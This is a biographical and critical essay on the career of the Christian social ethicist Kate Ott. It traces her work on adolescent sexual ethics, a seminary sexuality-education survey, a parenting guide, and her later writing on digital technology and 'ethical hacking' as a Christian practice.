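# Kate Ott: the career of a Christian social ethicist, from sexuality education to digital technology

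## Theological training and the question of young people's moral agency

Kate Ott is an American scholar of Christian social ethics, the study of how Christians should judge and change social arrangements as well as individual conduct. She holds the Jerre and Mary Joy Stead chair at Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary in Evanston, Illinois, and directs its Stead Center for Ethics and Values. A seminary is a graduate school of religion that trains clergy, teachers, researchers and people who go on to work for charities. Ott has written mostly about sexuality education and, later, digital technology, for parents and churches as well as scholars.

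On her Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary faculty page, *Kate Ott*, Ott says her teaching of ethics does not start with "a list of do's and don'ts". A rule-based approach responds to each new practice by listing what people may and may not do. Ott's early objection to this approach concerned teenagers. She held that they have moral agency, meaning the capacity to make moral choices and be answerable for them, and that churches were wrong to treat them as if they lacked it.

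### Wisconsin, Yale and Union

The dates of Ott's training come from her *Curriculum Vitae* (2022). Nearly everything about her motives and what her teachers told her comes from FTE's *Theology at Work in the World*, a podcast interview from around 2022. Some of the conversations she recounts there had taken place more than twenty years earlier, and she is the only source for them.

Ott grew up Catholic near Milwaukee and took a B.A. in English literature and women's and gender studies at the University of Wisconsin-Madison (1995-1998). In her courses she learned how oppression works through social structures, though she had been raised to believe that people could work their way out of it. For a senior project she interviewed members of the Catholic campus ministry about gendered images of God. A classmate replied that the project couldn't be about liberation, since religion was the problem,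 and Ott came close to agreeing. The campus chaplain, a Catholic woman who had studied at Harvard Divinity School, told her that many other people were already asking her questions and that she should go to seminary to ask them there. Ott had thought of seminaries as places for training priests.

Ott chose Yale Divinity School (M.A.R., a master's degree in religion, 1998-2000) because of Margaret Farley, a nun who wrote about sexuality and gender in the Catholic church. In her best-known book, *Just Love* (2006), Farley judges sexual relationships by whether they are just. At Yale, Ott also met Letty Russell, a leading figure in feminist theology, which starts from women's experience of injustice. Russell wanted churches to turn the biblical idea of hospitality into social activism, or "hospitality with justice", a phrase from a lecture reported in the Harvard Gazette article *Use differences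 to unite, not divide, says Tillich lecturer* (2006).

Ott says the idea of a doctorate came from Russell. Ott wanted to stay in direct service and thought that work on the ground was the only way to change the system. Russell pointed out that books had changed how Ott saw the problem, and that most of the people who wrote them were activists too. This is the only one of Ott's mentorships that is well documented outside the interview. Ott was Russell's teaching assistant at Yale from 2004. After Russell died in July 2007, Ott and J. Shannon Clarkson used Russell's notes, lectures and syllabi to put together the book she had meant to write, *Just Hospitality*, according to The Christian Century's review.

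Ott did her doctorate at Union Theological Seminary in New York (2002-2006), studying with emilie townes, who writes the name in lower case and works in womanist theology, which starts from Black women's experience of injustice. Ott says less about what townes taught her than about what she learned from her other teachers. In the interview, she associates townes with an education that came mostly from scholars of color and that, she says, kept her from being "shaped by a traditional academy". According to her CV, Ott published a three-page piece on womanism, youth and sexuality in Union's journal in 2004 and assisted townes with a course on Christian protest in the United States in 2005. At Union she also found a group of scholars who had begun serious academic work on children.

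### Two groups of young people, five miles apart

While at Yale, Ott worked weekend and night shifts in Connecticut's youth-justice programs. The state was trying to keep teenagers out of detention, and non-profits ran programs for them before and after a court ruled on their cases. Many of the teenagers had been sent there for truancy or for selling drugs for other dealers. Ott recalls that one program had three girls, and that staff told them to put on oversized T-shirts every time they arrived.

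In Farley's course on sexual ethics, Ott asked how the material applied to the teenagers she was working with. Farley answered that the course was about adults. She did not know how it applied to youth, still less to these teenagers, and told Ott she would have to figure that out. Ott took the reply as permission to do so, and calls it the first seed of her later work.

A fellow student then recruited Ott as youth minister for a Methodist church, promising to teach her all the Methodism she needed in one summer. According to her CV, she directed Christian education and youth ministries at Fairfield Grace United Methodist Church from 2001 to 2005. She also worked in a "safe home", an emergency shelter for children whom the state had just removed from dangerous households. Children stayed from a week to 90 days and might arrive at one in the morning. Fairfield is very wealthy, while neighboring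 Bridgeport is among the poorest cities in Connecticut. Ott says the church and the shelter were about five miles apart.

Ott was struck by how similarly adults in both places viewed the young people. She told FTE that the adults saw them as having no agency and needing some larger system to save them. That meant schooling and a church upbringing for the Fairfield children, and for the others, rescue from violence and poverty "by probably the same people".

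The parallel needs a limit, which Ott doesn't mention in the interview. A child whom the state removes from a violent home at night does need a larger system to step in. Ott's point is stronger as a claim about whether the adults who intervene afterwards treat the child as someone with her own judgment.

### The argument

Ott's dissertation, "The Education of Deciding Morals: Youth, Sexuality Education, and the U.S ...", was on adolescent sexual ethics and never became a book. The fullest early statement of its argument is her journal article *Re-Thinking Adolescent Sexual Ethics* (2007), which draws on the dissertation's second chapter.

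Ott starts from the message American churches were giving teenagers, which was often only to abstain from sex until marriage. She calls this an "act-centered" ethic because it sorts acts into permitted and forbidden and barely addresses how two people treat each other. Adults defended withholding information by saying that it encourages sex. Ott replies that this argument assumes teenagers know nothing already and treats them as infants who become adults only when they marry. She also cites research that found effective sexuality education helped young people delay intercourse. In a survey of religiously active teenagers that she relies on, four in ten said their congregation portrayed sex in a healthy and positive way, and 89 percent said they got inadequate information on making sexual decisions.

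Her evidence for agency is a set of first-person accounts from teenagers in the same research project. A boy from a Reformed church had drawn up his own questions without adult help: whether both people were willing, had contraception, could cope with a baby, and loved each other. A girl had nearly had sex with her boyfriend, as her friends had with theirs. After one youth-group discussion she decided to wait, but she also declined to make the abstinence pledge her minister wanted. Ott treats the two refusals together as a "coming to agency", since agreeing to either would have committed the girl to something she wasn't ready for. A Southern Baptist boy had made such a pledge as a freshman and later set it aside because he and his girlfriend were sure they would marry, but the couple broke up.

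Ott picked these accounts from a larger pool, so they can't show how common such reasoning is, but they are enough to rebut the claim that teenagers are incapable of it. Even the Baptist boy's case supports her, because although he later judged that he had reasoned badly, he held himself answerable for it, which is part of agency. It is more awkward for her argument that every teenager she quotes belongs to a church. The article leaves out the young people from the courts and the shelter, who by Ott's account did so much to start the project.

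Ott's norms for teenage relationships are those of many adult sexual ethics: consent, honesty, no exploitation or coercion, mutual pleasure, and protection against pregnancy and disease. She adds a norm of social justice from Farley's *Just Love*. Farley holds that a society owes a certain justice to all its members as sexual beings, and that they have the same claim on others for security and a place in the community "whatever the sexual status of persons". Ott extends this to adolescents, whom Farley had said her course did not cover. If they are owed justice too, a church that leaves them ignorant fails in a duty to educate them.

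In one of Ott's worksheets, a teenager works through a dilemma by identifying the decision, who is involved, what follows from saying yes or no, and what feelings each answer will bring. A line headed "my standards" is left blank for the teenager to fill in. Role-play comes next, on the ground that deciding to say no is much easier than saying it to a person who is pushing. Ott suggests that churches shift from teaching teenagers to say no to teaching them when to say yes, across everything from friendship and hugging to intercourse, as fits their stage of development.

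Ott writes that this approach can help whatever stance a church takes on sexual behavior. That claim seems too broad, because she also wants teenagers to have real freedom to explore both sides of a dilemma and to ask why a given answer is right. A church that believes God forbids sex outside marriage can teach its reasons and help teenagers practice saying no, but it can't treat the question as open without changing its stance. Ott and such a church disagree partly about sex itself, so better teaching methods won't resolve their disagreement.

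Ott continued to make her case to congregations in *Beyond 'Just say No!'* (2010), published on a religion website. She argued that faith communities can help adolescents define their own values about the body and give them room to think about responsibility in relationships.

### "This isn't ethics"

Ott presented part of the dissertation to the Society of Christian Ethics, the discipline's professional association in North America. She recalls that one reviewer wrote, "this isn't ethics, this is Christian education". She gives no date, but the paper in her CV that fits is "Promoting the Moral Agency of Youth", from the society's meeting in Phoenix in January 2006. The comment is known only from Ott's account, which doesn't include the reviewer's reasons.

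There is a decent case for separating ethics from education, since ethics asks which norms hold and why, while education asks how to pass them on. *The Christian Ethics of Children* (2004) similarly separates the ethics of children from the study of their spirituality or faith formation. If the paper resembled the article that followed a year later, in 2007, a reviewer could fairly have asked where the ethical argument was. That article takes its norms for relationships ready-made from a then-forthcoming open letter by the Religious Institute, the non-profit where Ott by then worked. Seven of its thirty-four numbered paragraphs are about teaching, and near the end Ott imagines a youth director going online to choose a curriculum.

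Ott also leaves unsettled whether adolescents are already moral agents. In some places she says they are and that churches must recognize it; in others she says their agency is "developing" and that education helps them become agents. She needs to argue for what agency consists of if they already have it, but if they acquire it through practice, then a study of how to provide that practice does look a lot like education.

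Ott's answer in the interview is that academic disciplines form no hierarchy, and that nobody can discuss children, ethics and theology together and leave education out. She adds that she had so many teachers who agreed with her that it was easy not to give in. That explains her confidence, but it doesn't show that the reviewer was wrong. The article contains a better reply. If justice requires churches to educate the young in making decisions, then the claim that they must do so is a moral judgment on a social arrangement, which is what Christian social ethics exists to make. (It doesn't follow that an ethicist should also design the role-plays.)

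Other scholars were questioning the boundary at the same time. John Wall observed in *Fallen Angels* (2004) that for a century or more Christian ethicists had mentioned children under topics such as war or marriage without making them a sustained subject of study. The theologian Bonnie Miller-McLemore (2006) described how, since the nineteenth century, the academic study of religion had increasingly left the study of children to religious education. By her account, the reviewer was following a habit of the field. In another article that year, she argued that the subject of children cut across the usual divisions of theology, an argument close to Ott's own reply.

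Ethics journals did publish work on the subject. Ott's 2007 article appeared in the *Journal of Lutheran Ethics*, and the ELCA, the Lutheran church behind the journal, introduced it as a case for rethinking sexual ethics for adolescents. Then, in the society's own journal, *Children and Moral Agency* (Traina, 2009) argued that children and adults alike should nearly always count as moral agents, because agency requires neither independence nor the ability to give rational reasons, and does not bring legal liability with it. On this view, all agents depend on others. The essay supplied an account of agency that Ott's article lacked. But Traina worked from philosophers, legal theorists and Augustine, so the essay's acceptance supports Ott's choice of subject more than her mixing of ethics with teaching method. By 2022 Ott was chairing doctoral work in this area, including *I Stumbled/I Caused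 You to Stumble* (Sawyer, 2022), which studied young people in evangelical purity culture as sexual and moral agents.

### Catholic posts

Ott's dissertation limited her job prospects, and her convictions limited them further. She told FTE that Catholic ethics jobs were closed to her because she would not sign a form saying she was willing to teach what the church thought. She would not compromise on full inclusion of LGBTQ people or an anti-racist approach. She admired the Catholics who kept fighting for these causes within the church, but had decided that her own work "had to be beyond the Catholic church".

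That decision was about employment and whose doctrine she would answer for, and it did not end her dealings with Catholics. According to her CV, she taught bioethics and other courses as an adjunct at Sacred Heart University, a Catholic institution in Connecticut, in 2007 and 2008. From 2015 to 2018 she sat on the board of Catholics for Choice, which supports abortion rights against the bishops' teaching. In February 2020 she preached for the online project Catholic Women Preach, whose profile of her, *Kate Ott*, calls her a "feminist, catholic scholar", with a small c. Since 2006 she has taught Sunday school at a Congregational church in Guilford, Connecticut. When she finished at Union that same year, she went to work full-time for the Religious Institute and taught on the side at schools in the Northeast.

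## Sexuality education with religious organizations

The Religious Institute was a non-profit in Westport, Connecticut. Debra Haffner, a Unitarian Universalist minister and sexologist, founded it in 2001 with the Baptist minister Larry Greenfield. She had run SIECUS, a national council on sexuality education, from 1988 to 2000, according to her HuffPost profile, *Rev. Debra Haffner*. She had also created the Religious Declaration on Sexual Morality, Justice, and Healing, which became the institute's founding document. According to the institute's Idealist listing, *Religious Institute*, its staff advised clergy and congregations about sexuality and advised sexual-health organizations about religion. The Christian Post described it as a liberal group that supported abortion rights and LGBT equality.

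Ott's CV lists her as a consultant there from 2004 and as deputy director from 2006 to 2011, though PBS captioned her as associate director in 2009. She told FTE that the job combined national advocacy for "sexual and reproductive justice" with work on sexuality education in denominations and local churches. She wrote guides for congregations on AIDS (2007) and assisted reproduction (2009). In January 2007 she spoke on adolescent ethics to the ELCA's task force on sexuality, and in 2008 she spoke to Planned Parenthood leaders and educators about reaching faith communities.

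### Thirty-six seminaries

Ott argued in 2007 that churches owe teenagers an education in sexual decisions. Her largest project at the institute examined whether seminaries were training clergy to provide it. The institute and Union Theological Seminary released the 52-page report, *Sex and the Seminary*, on January 8, 2009. In it, Ott scored 36 seminaries and rabbinical schools on three groups of criteria: their teaching, their policies on discrimination, harassment and inclusion, and their support for advocacy on sexuality.

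The institute first chose seminaries where faculty or leaders had endorsed the Religious Declaration, then added others that its advisers recommended for regional and religious variety. This non-random selection produced 50 schools that already had at least some conversation about sexuality, and 36 of them completed the survey. Most were mainline Protestant or had no single denomination, according to ReligionLink, a guide for journalists; four were rabbinical schools and one was Catholic. Each school received $700 and named a coordinator, who answered up to 120 questions, mainly about the 2006-2007 academic year.

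| Finding | Schools, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Required a course on sexuality issues for religious professionals | 1 |
| Required a course in LGBT or queer studies | 2 |
| Required a course in sexual ethics | 6 |
| Offered a course on sexuality issues for religious professionals | 12 |
| Offered a course in LGBT or queer studies | 10 |
| Offered a course in women's or feminist studies | 31 |
| Had a sexual harassment policy | 35 |
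| Required harassment-prevention training for all ministry students | 26 |
| Met at least two-thirds of the institute's criteria | 10 |

The public heard that more than nine in ten schools required no full-semester sexuality course. That is true of courses on sexuality issues for religious professionals and of courses in LGBT studies, each considered separately. But six of the 36 schools required sexual ethics. If that counts as a sexuality course, at most 30 schools (83 percent) had no requirement.

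Anyone with a school's catalog and handbook could check the counts of courses and policies, whether or not they shared the institute's views. But the counts can't supply a national rate, because they cover only 36 hand-picked schools, and the main accrediting association reported having 251 members. ReligionLink therefore went too far in reporting that the study had found "the majority of U.S. seminaries" wanting. The Religion Dispatches commentary *Sex and the Seminary* observed that the participants tended to be progressive schools already working on the subject, and expressed more concern about the rest. Schools outside the sample probably offered even fewer courses of the kind the institute wanted.

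The overall score is harder to interpret, because it adds together things that needn't go together. A school gained credit for teaching about sexuality, but also for the share of women among its leaders and for full inclusion of gay and transgender people, which the institute took to cover ordination and the blessing of same-sex unions. A conservative seminary could require two years of sexual ethics and still score badly. The institute's label for a passing school, "sexually healthy and responsible", therefore measures agreement with the institute as well as training. (There is no sign that the scoring favored friends: neither Union, the co-publisher, nor Yale was among the ten schools that passed in 2009.)

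The survey also did not test whether graduates of high-scoring schools make better counselors, and at the time nobody had measured what sexuality training does for clergy. The closest evidence was another survey by the institute, from 2008, in which 38 percent of progressive clergy agreed that seminary had prepared them adequately for sexuality issues in their congregations. That result suggests a need for such training, at least in the view of clergy sympathetic to the institute.

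### "They're still talking about the issue"

According to *Seminaries and Sex* (Valente, 2009), which aired on PBS, some clergy objected to the report, arguing that seminaries can't teach everything and that students come mainly to study biblical texts, reflect and pray, with practical skills second. Alice Hunt, the president of Chicago Theological Seminary, thought this was a legitimate point. She said that a school that took up sexuality, race and gender would have to re-examine everything it taught, and "that's a lot of hard work". Her seminary had scored well and offered several courses on sexuality but required none.

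The historian of religion Martin Marty had met with seminary leaders for years. In *Sex and Seminaries*, Marty (2009) wrote that they "wince or groan" at each new request, and that requests to cover popular culture, science, war and technology were arriving while budgets shrank. He expected denominations with rules against LGBT studies not to consider the call for them. He still called the report "an important wake-up call", because ministers would be dealing with disputes over same-sex marriage for another thirty years.

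Ott told Valente that seminaries without courses on sexuality are "still talking about the issue", only "from silence and from a negative perspective", and that students hear the message. The survey gives her some support. More than twice as many schools required harassment training as offered a course on sexuality for religious professionals, so the curriculum at many schools might present sex only as a hazard. Lillian Daniel, a pastor in Illinois, recalled that a divinity-school teacher's only instruction on the subject was "Never, ever, ever" with anyone in the congregation, with the verb left out.

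But silence about money or war teaches students something too, and a seminary with room for one more course has to choose. Ott's reply shows that leaving out sexuality does harm, but not that it does more harm than leaving out the other subjects on Marty's list. Daniel offered a better reason for putting sexuality first: people often come to a pastor to say something once, and "we may be their only stop". A pastor can refer a couple with a long-running problem to a therapist, but has to answer someone who will speak only once.

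Ott rejected the contrast between sexuality education and the study and prayer that, objectors said, students come for. She said most faith traditions hold that God gave people sexuality, so it has theological meaning and is already part of what seminaries study. Her argument is persuasive against anyone who thinks of the subject as purely a matter of technique, but it supports an evening in a theology class, which Chicago already had, more readily than a required semester.

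### The second phase

Hunt's worry about the work involved was tested on a small scale when the institute invited three schools with clear shortcomings in the first survey to take part in a trial: Yale Divinity School, the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York, and Brite Divinity School in Texas. Each agreed to meet two-thirds of the criteria by spring 2011 and received $5,000 a year for two years. Institute staff drew up recommendations, planned at least three visits to each campus, helped revise policies, and ran workshops.

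Haffner (2012), the institute's director, reported the results in *Meet 2012's Sexually Healthy Seminaries*. The Jewish Theological Seminary developed two full-semester courses on sexuality and began requiring rabbinical students to take at least one sexuality-related course, along with misconduct training. Yale also began requiring a sexuality-related course and expanded its required misconduct workshop to cover sexual health and LGBT issues. Brite added a course on sexuality and pastoral care. Union, which was not one of the three pilot schools, introduced a required misconduct class and "greatly increased" its offerings.

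These claims are more credible because they are specific enough to check, but Haffner was reporting on her own organization's project. Her phrase "sexuality-related course" is also looser than the survey's categories, and she doesn't say whether a course in sexual ethics or feminist theology would satisfy the rule. Ott's CV slightly supports the claim that new teaching took place. She taught "Body and Soul: Ministry for Sexuality and Justice" at Yale in spring 2010 and led a session on professional boundaries at the Jewish Theological Seminary in January 2011. Some of the teaching at the pilot schools therefore came from the institute's own deputy director.

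The number of passing schools rose from ten in 2009 to 20 in early 2012 and 28 by June 2013, and the institute later told Religion News Service that it had reached 30. Haffner doesn't give the total number of schools assessed, so the rise could reflect schools changing, more schools coming forward, or both. Boston University School of Theology valued its score of 93 percent enough to publicize it, along with the institute's remark that only one school (Union) met every criterion. Ott had left the institute in 2011, before the counts from 2012 onward.

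### *Sex + Faith*

Ott told FTE that she couldn't turn her dissertation into a book, largely because "it didn't fit anywhere". Through the institute she got to know people at church publishing houses, who suggested that she write for parents and religious leaders instead. She thought that if she agreed she would "never fully be accepted in the academy", but she decided that full acceptance was never going to happen anyway and went ahead.

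Her survey suggests the fear was reasonable. Senior professors, adjuncts and lecturers taught 76 of the 85 full-semester sexuality courses at the 36 schools, while junior professors hoping for tenure mostly avoided them. The fear proved too pessimistic in her case, as Drew Theological School hired her as an assistant professor in 2011, two years before the book appeared, and promoted her in 2017.

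*Sex + Faith* (2013) is a guide for parents that covers children from birth to age eighteen in four stages. Ott tells parents they are already sexuality educators even if they have never mentioned sex, because children notice how their parents treat their own bodies, each other, and men and women in general. She makes the same argument about seminaries that are silent about sex, but it works better for parents, who can't leave the subject out as a seminary can. A parent changing a diaper has to react somehow when the baby finds its genitals.

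In one of Ott's examples, a toddler hides from Aunt Maria instead of hugging her goodbye. Ott suggests that the parent tell the child that she chooses who touches her body but that leaving without a goodbye is impolite, and then help her wave. The child learns about consent long before it has anything to do with sex. Ott wants parents to teach the proper names for genitals in the same tone they use for "elbow", partly so that a child can report abuse accurately. When young children play doctor, she wants the parent to explain calmly that bodies are good and also private. Ott later called this kind of teaching holistic sexuality education because it covers bodies, relationships, identity and values, while other programs deal only with abstinence or risk. This approach also extends her claim about moral agency to children far younger than the teenagers she began with.

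Ott asks parents to explain their rules. "You can't wear that" expresses a value without explaining it, she told Publishers Weekly. Her own family discusses whether an outfit fits their belief that God made their bodies and that they should treat them with respect. She responded in Patheos' *Talking 'Bout Sex … and Faith* to parents who fear that talking about sex encourages it. Children who hear nothing at home, she said, will learn elsewhere, from people who don't share the family's faith. She also repeated her 2007 point that informed young people tend to delay sex.

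In the National Catholic Reporter article *Author helps make 'the talk' a continuing conversation*, Schlumpf (2014) contrasted the book with chastity programs in which girls wear rings to mark a promise to their fathers. She most valued the book's ready-made answers, including one for a child who asks about erectile dysfunction after seeing an advertisement during a game. She wanted more stories from Ott's own life, but expected progressive Catholics to find the book more helpful than some Catholic ones.

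Ott's book is progressive, although Publishers Weekly described it as a guide for Christian parents "of all stripes". It includes quizzes with an answer key that, as Ott states openly, rewards gender equality and comfort with sexuality. Parents get a question wrong if they respond to a child's report that Malcolm is wearing nail polish with "I can't believe his parents let him do that", or if they tell a small boy that only boys and girls from different families can marry. A traditional parent could follow Ott's advice about Aunt Maria and still fail the quiz, because the book promotes some of the values it asks families to discuss.

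Ott also took the material to churches. Her CV lists weekends at Presbyterian and Lutheran congregations from 2014 on, with a Sunday sermon and separate workshops for parents, pre-teens and teenagers. She wrote that families she met at churches had "regularly tested and tweaked" her approach. Their feedback is useful, but it can't show whether the children later made different decisions.

### Teaching the teachers

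From 2014 to 2016, Ott co-led a $20,000 project on teaching sexuality and religion, with money from the Wabash Center, which supports teaching in theology and religious studies. She regularly worked on this subject with Darryl Stephens, who had co-edited a 2013 book on professional sexual ethics to which she contributed. They co-wrote an article on the subject in 2017 and co-edited *Teaching Sexuality and Religion in Higher Education* (2020).

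After the 2009 survey, which counted courses, Ott turned to how such courses should be taught. In *Inviting Perspective Transformation*, Ott (2017) observes that many instructors reduce discomfort by treating sexuality purely as content to learn. She thinks this fails future ministers, particularly any who are in turmoil over their own sexuality. She has students examine how experience and culture have shaped them, aiming for "perspective transformation, not values change".

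That assurance matters in a classroom where students disagree and the professor gives the grades. It also departs from the institute's criteria, under which seminarians were expected to develop a commitment to gender and sexual justice, which is itself a value. In practice, Ott's teaching may still change students' values, since a student who comes to see a conviction as a product of upbringing may well hold it less firmly. Ott can fairly say that she doesn't require this change, but she can't promise that her method doesn't encourage it.

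Her four-page essay *Becoming a Christian Sexuality Educator* (2021) calls for holistic sexuality education in churches and seminaries to help people flourish and to combat sexual violence and trauma. Ott argues that the scholarship and teaching methods already exist, but that the "ethical commitment" to integrate them across the curriculum is missing. Twelve years earlier, Hunt had said that this integration would mean re-examining everything a seminary teaches. Good teaching materials make it easier, but a school still has to find faculty time and decide what to drop from the curriculum.

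## The Drew years and the turn to digital technology

Ott taught for more than a decade at Drew Theological School, a Methodist seminary in Madison, New Jersey. According to her CV, she started as a part-time lecturer in 2009-2010, while still at the Religious Institute, teaching a course on children and moral agency called "Coloring Outside the Lines". She became an assistant professor in 2011, an associate professor in 2017, and a full professor in 2021.

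Ott told FTE that she had missed learning and teaching while working in non-profits, and that she didn't want to be "an activist only" for the rest of her life, surviving on grants. She intended to keep combining scholarship, work with churches and advocacy, and had to decide only which of them would pay her salary. Drew's values and her colleagues there suited her, though she found that seminaries struggle for money much as non-profits do.

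Drew also gave her work outside the seminary. From 2015 to 2018 she was University Scholar of Everyday Ethics, a donor-funded post. Drew University's *Theo School Focus on Faculty with Kate Ott* (2021) calls her the university's first Everyday Ethics professor and says she taught students in all three of its schools. From 2016 she served on the university's committee for digital humanities (the use of computing in subjects such as history and literature), which had a $410,000 Mellon grant. By then she had been speaking and writing about technology for about four years.

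### From a feminist blog to digital ethics

Ott had never taken a course on digital ethics when she began to teach one, according to *Do Catholics need a new code of ethics for the digital age?*, a June 2019 interview in U.S. Catholic. Her doctoral program had taught her nothing about technology. She said when social media, blogging and Twitter arrived, she began to ask how they were "helping or hindering justice efforts".

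Ott gained practical experience from 2006 to 2016 by editing the website and blog of Feminist Studies in Religion, an organization that publishes an academic journal. In November 2012 she gave a paper in Chicago on how such blogs might affect scholarship. The blog Feminism and Religion published a version as *Re-envisioning the Academy as 'Open Source' Community* (2012), with a reply by the Catholic theologian Mary Hunt.

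Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. Ott compared it to her teacher Letty Russell's "just hospitality", in which a community welcomes strangers without knowing what will come of it. She argued that universities treat only new ideas as real knowledge, and she wanted them to give equal credit for organizing existing material, improving it, and opening it to more people. As a junior professor who needed publications for tenure, she had a practical reason to ask whether blogging is scholarship. She also asked whether readers' comments could serve as peer review and whether a link counts as a citation, and left the questions open.

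Hunt was happy to accept links and had just written a chapter that used them in place of footnotes, but she wanted the same rigor online as in print. Ott had observed that free online courses existed alongside universities that charged fees, and Hunt wondered how long students would pay for what they could get free. She pointed out that writers were already losing income as readers came to expect free information.

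Ott went further in *Creating Open Source Community*, a 2014 book chapter, where she called open source a "technological embodiment of just hospitality". That comparison suits WordPress, the open-source software behind the blog, much better than it suits Facebook and Twitter, which are owned by companies and which users can change very little. Ott takes account of this in her 2018 journal article on social media and feminist values. She writes that openness and collaboration fit feminist values in theory, but that the companies' business models and algorithms increasingly shape what people can do on the platforms.

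In *Ethics for Child Thriving in a Digital Age*, a 2023 magazine article, Ott gives another origin for her interest in technology. Over a decade earlier, she writes, adults and teenagers in the congregations she worked with were increasingly asking how technology changed where they got information, how they met people and what they revealed about themselves. This account also fits the dates, since in February 2013, three months after the Chicago paper, she led a workshop called "Is There an App for That? Parenting, Technology, and Faith" at a church in Branford, Connecticut.

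In 2014 she wrote study guides for churches, including one on defining pornography. In another, *What Digital Story Are You Writing?*, high schoolers compare their online identities with their identities as Christians. The following year she taught two webinars for Drew, one on thinking theologically about technology and the other on technology and sexuality. She thus came to digital technology through sexuality education as well as feminist publishing.

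### *Christian Ethics for a Digital Society*

The book came out in December 2018. Ott told U.S. Catholic that she wanted to give readers a process they could repeat with technologies she hadn't covered. Readers first build digital literacy by learning how a technology works, why its makers built it that way, and how it shapes their behavior and relationships. They then turn to their faith and ask what God requires each person to do or be. Finally, they choose practices, which may mean using the technology for that purpose, changing how they use it, or drawing back from it.

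Ott contrasts this with the habit of starting from a theological premise and applying it to technology. The contrast is less sharp in the table of contents of *Christian Ethics for a Digital Society* (2018), where the chapter on algorithms takes up the Tower of Babel, the biblical story in which God breaks up humanity's single language, before it gets to data, and the chapter on online records starts with sin. Starting without a premise would be hard, since anyone who looks for injustice in a search engine has already decided that injustice matters. The more defensible part of Ott's claim is that what Christians learn about technology should be able to change their ethics, and she says she is open to this.

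Her treatment of permanent records illustrates the process. In an essay for the Christian magazine Sojourners, Ott starts with a phone that used a calendar entry to estimate the drive time to a child's game. She explains that digital media have made information quick and easy to share, but they also archive every share, post and comment. Together, these records show where people get their news, which causes they support and where they are.

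Ott then draws on forgiveness and on metanoia, a New Testament word for a change of heart and conduct. One of the book's headings is "to forget or to forgive". Forgetting is no longer realistic if the record stays online, but forgiveness never depended on forgetting. Ott holds that forgiveness "requires ongoing accountability", in which people must admit what they did and behave differently, and others must give them room to do so.

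In 2019 a photo surfaced from Virginia governor Ralph Northam's 1984 medical-school yearbook, showing one person in blackface and another in a Ku Klux Klan costume. Ott told U.S. Catholic that this was wrong without question, but she objected to outrage that aims at "erasing that person", because it lets everyone else treat racism as his problem alone. She suggested giving Northam a year and a set of goals for work against white supremacy, with impeachment if he failed. In the book she discusses Ray Rice, a football player whom police arrested in 2014 for assaulting his fiancée. By her account, Rice did everything the public and the league asked of him and still never played another game. She asked why anyone would do the work of changing if they lose everything either way.

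Northam is an awkward case because a change of heart has to start with admitting what one did, and he apologized for appearing in the photo, then denied being in it a day later. Both examples also confuse forgiveness with keeping a job. Rice's fiancée could forgive him, but a team that declined to sign him wasn't withholding forgiveness, because it had none to give.

Ott's argument is stronger as a point about incentives. People have less reason to change if an old record will count against them just as heavily afterwards. This applies even more to someone unknown, whose worst post turns up whenever an employer searches their name. But Ott's proposal depends on somebody having the authority to set a person goals and announce that they have met them, and someone unknown has no legislature to do this.

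### Ethical hacking and the reviews

The book's last chapter is about ethical hacking. In computer security, the phrase means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Ott uses it to mean creatively changing how people use or design a technology so that it serves values they have chosen. She links it to the biblical image of beating swords into plowshares. She had published a short piece called "Hacking the System" in 2015, and she was still using the term in *Prospects and Perils* (2025), her presentation on AI, which has a slide on "Hacking as a Christian ethic."

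Ethical hacking applies the open-source ideal to technology that mostly isn't open source, so users can change less of it. A feminist group that runs its blog on WordPress can rewrite the software, but on Facebook it can hack only its own use of the platform, by choosing what to post, whom to follow and a few settings. To change the design, it would have to persuade the company or a government.

The Christian ethicist David Gushee (2019) called Ott's book "excellent" in his Christian Century review, *Ethical hacks for managing our adolescent technologies*. He wrote that most people use a digital language created by others without understanding its structure or purpose, and that Ott explains both. He highlighted her reading of Babel, which holds that technology companies are building one shared language, as the people at Babel did, while their algorithms give each user a separate world designed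 to please and to sell. Facebook, for example, will keep showing people material that reinforces their racism if their behavior suggests they want it. Gushee also admired her effort to trace where the materials in smartphones come from and where discarded phones end up. His closest thing to a complaint was that the book, though under 200 pages, "is not a fast read".

Gushee thought every Christian living with digital technology should read Ott's *Christian Ethics for a Digital Society* (2018). Publishers Weekly found its argument cogent but predicted a narrower audience of "Christian technology enthusiasts". The book also received reviews in Ott's own discipline, from Jones (2020) in the *Journal of Moral Theology* and Ficatier (2020) in *Studies in Christian Ethics*.

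Neither Gushee nor Publishers Weekly asked how far users can hack a platform they don't own. They also didn't discuss a tension in how Ott assigns blame. She told U.S. Catholic that digital technology is "fundamentally changing who I am", but in the same interview she said of loneliness that "the problem isn't the technology itself". If technology changes people that deeply, its design could well be part of why some of them are lonely. Christianity Today's *The Internet's Sins Are Our Sins. But It Shouldn't Escape All Blame* (2024) makes a similar complaint about another book, *The Web We Weave*, whose author criticizes panic over technology but forgets that tools shape their users. Ott generally recognizes this influence, but her remark on loneliness doesn't allow for it.

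### Screen limits and unplugging

Gushee described smartphones as the place "where attention spans go to die", and praised Ott for going far beyond such obvious issues. But those issues are the pressing ones for many parents. Around the time of Ott's Branford workshop, Jim Daly reported in *5 Faith-Building Apps for Children* that parents were writing to the evangelical group Focus on the Family to ask how much screen time was safe. His answer was moderation. No heading in Ott's table of contents mentions attention or overuse.

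Ott told U.S. Catholic that she had mostly seen Christian communities take a rule-based approach, such as limiting screen time or supervising children's internet use. People who give this advice have good reasons. An interviewee in Christianity Today's *Technology and Teens* (2015) argued that devices built around menus train children to expect choices and to pick whatever keeps them happy. Concordia Publishing House's *Harnessing Technology So It Doesn't Harness Us* starts from the instruction in Deuteronomy that parents talk about God's commands with their children when they sit at home. A parent who brings a phone to the dinner table is less available for that conversation. Sojourners' *Internet* page includes Pope Francis's similar warning in 2015 that being "too attached to the computer" is bad for the soul.

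Ott herself may supply the best argument for limits. In her 2023 article, she mentions that designers use behavioral psychology to keep people online. A child with a phone therefore has to resist the work of professionals whose job is to make it hard to put down. If the family has already decided that phones go away at nine, the child doesn't have to do that alone every night. Parents can also introduce such a rule right away, without first learning how an algorithm works.

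Ott objects to unplugging mainly because it cuts people off from each other. She says adults have taken children from one supervised activity to the next until the children have no free places to gather in person, so their friendships have moved online. She asks parents to picture the 50 or 60 friends on the other side of the connection. She also doubts that being together in person is always better, and tells of a parent who felt close to distant relatives online but "completely disconnected" sitting in church among 200 people.

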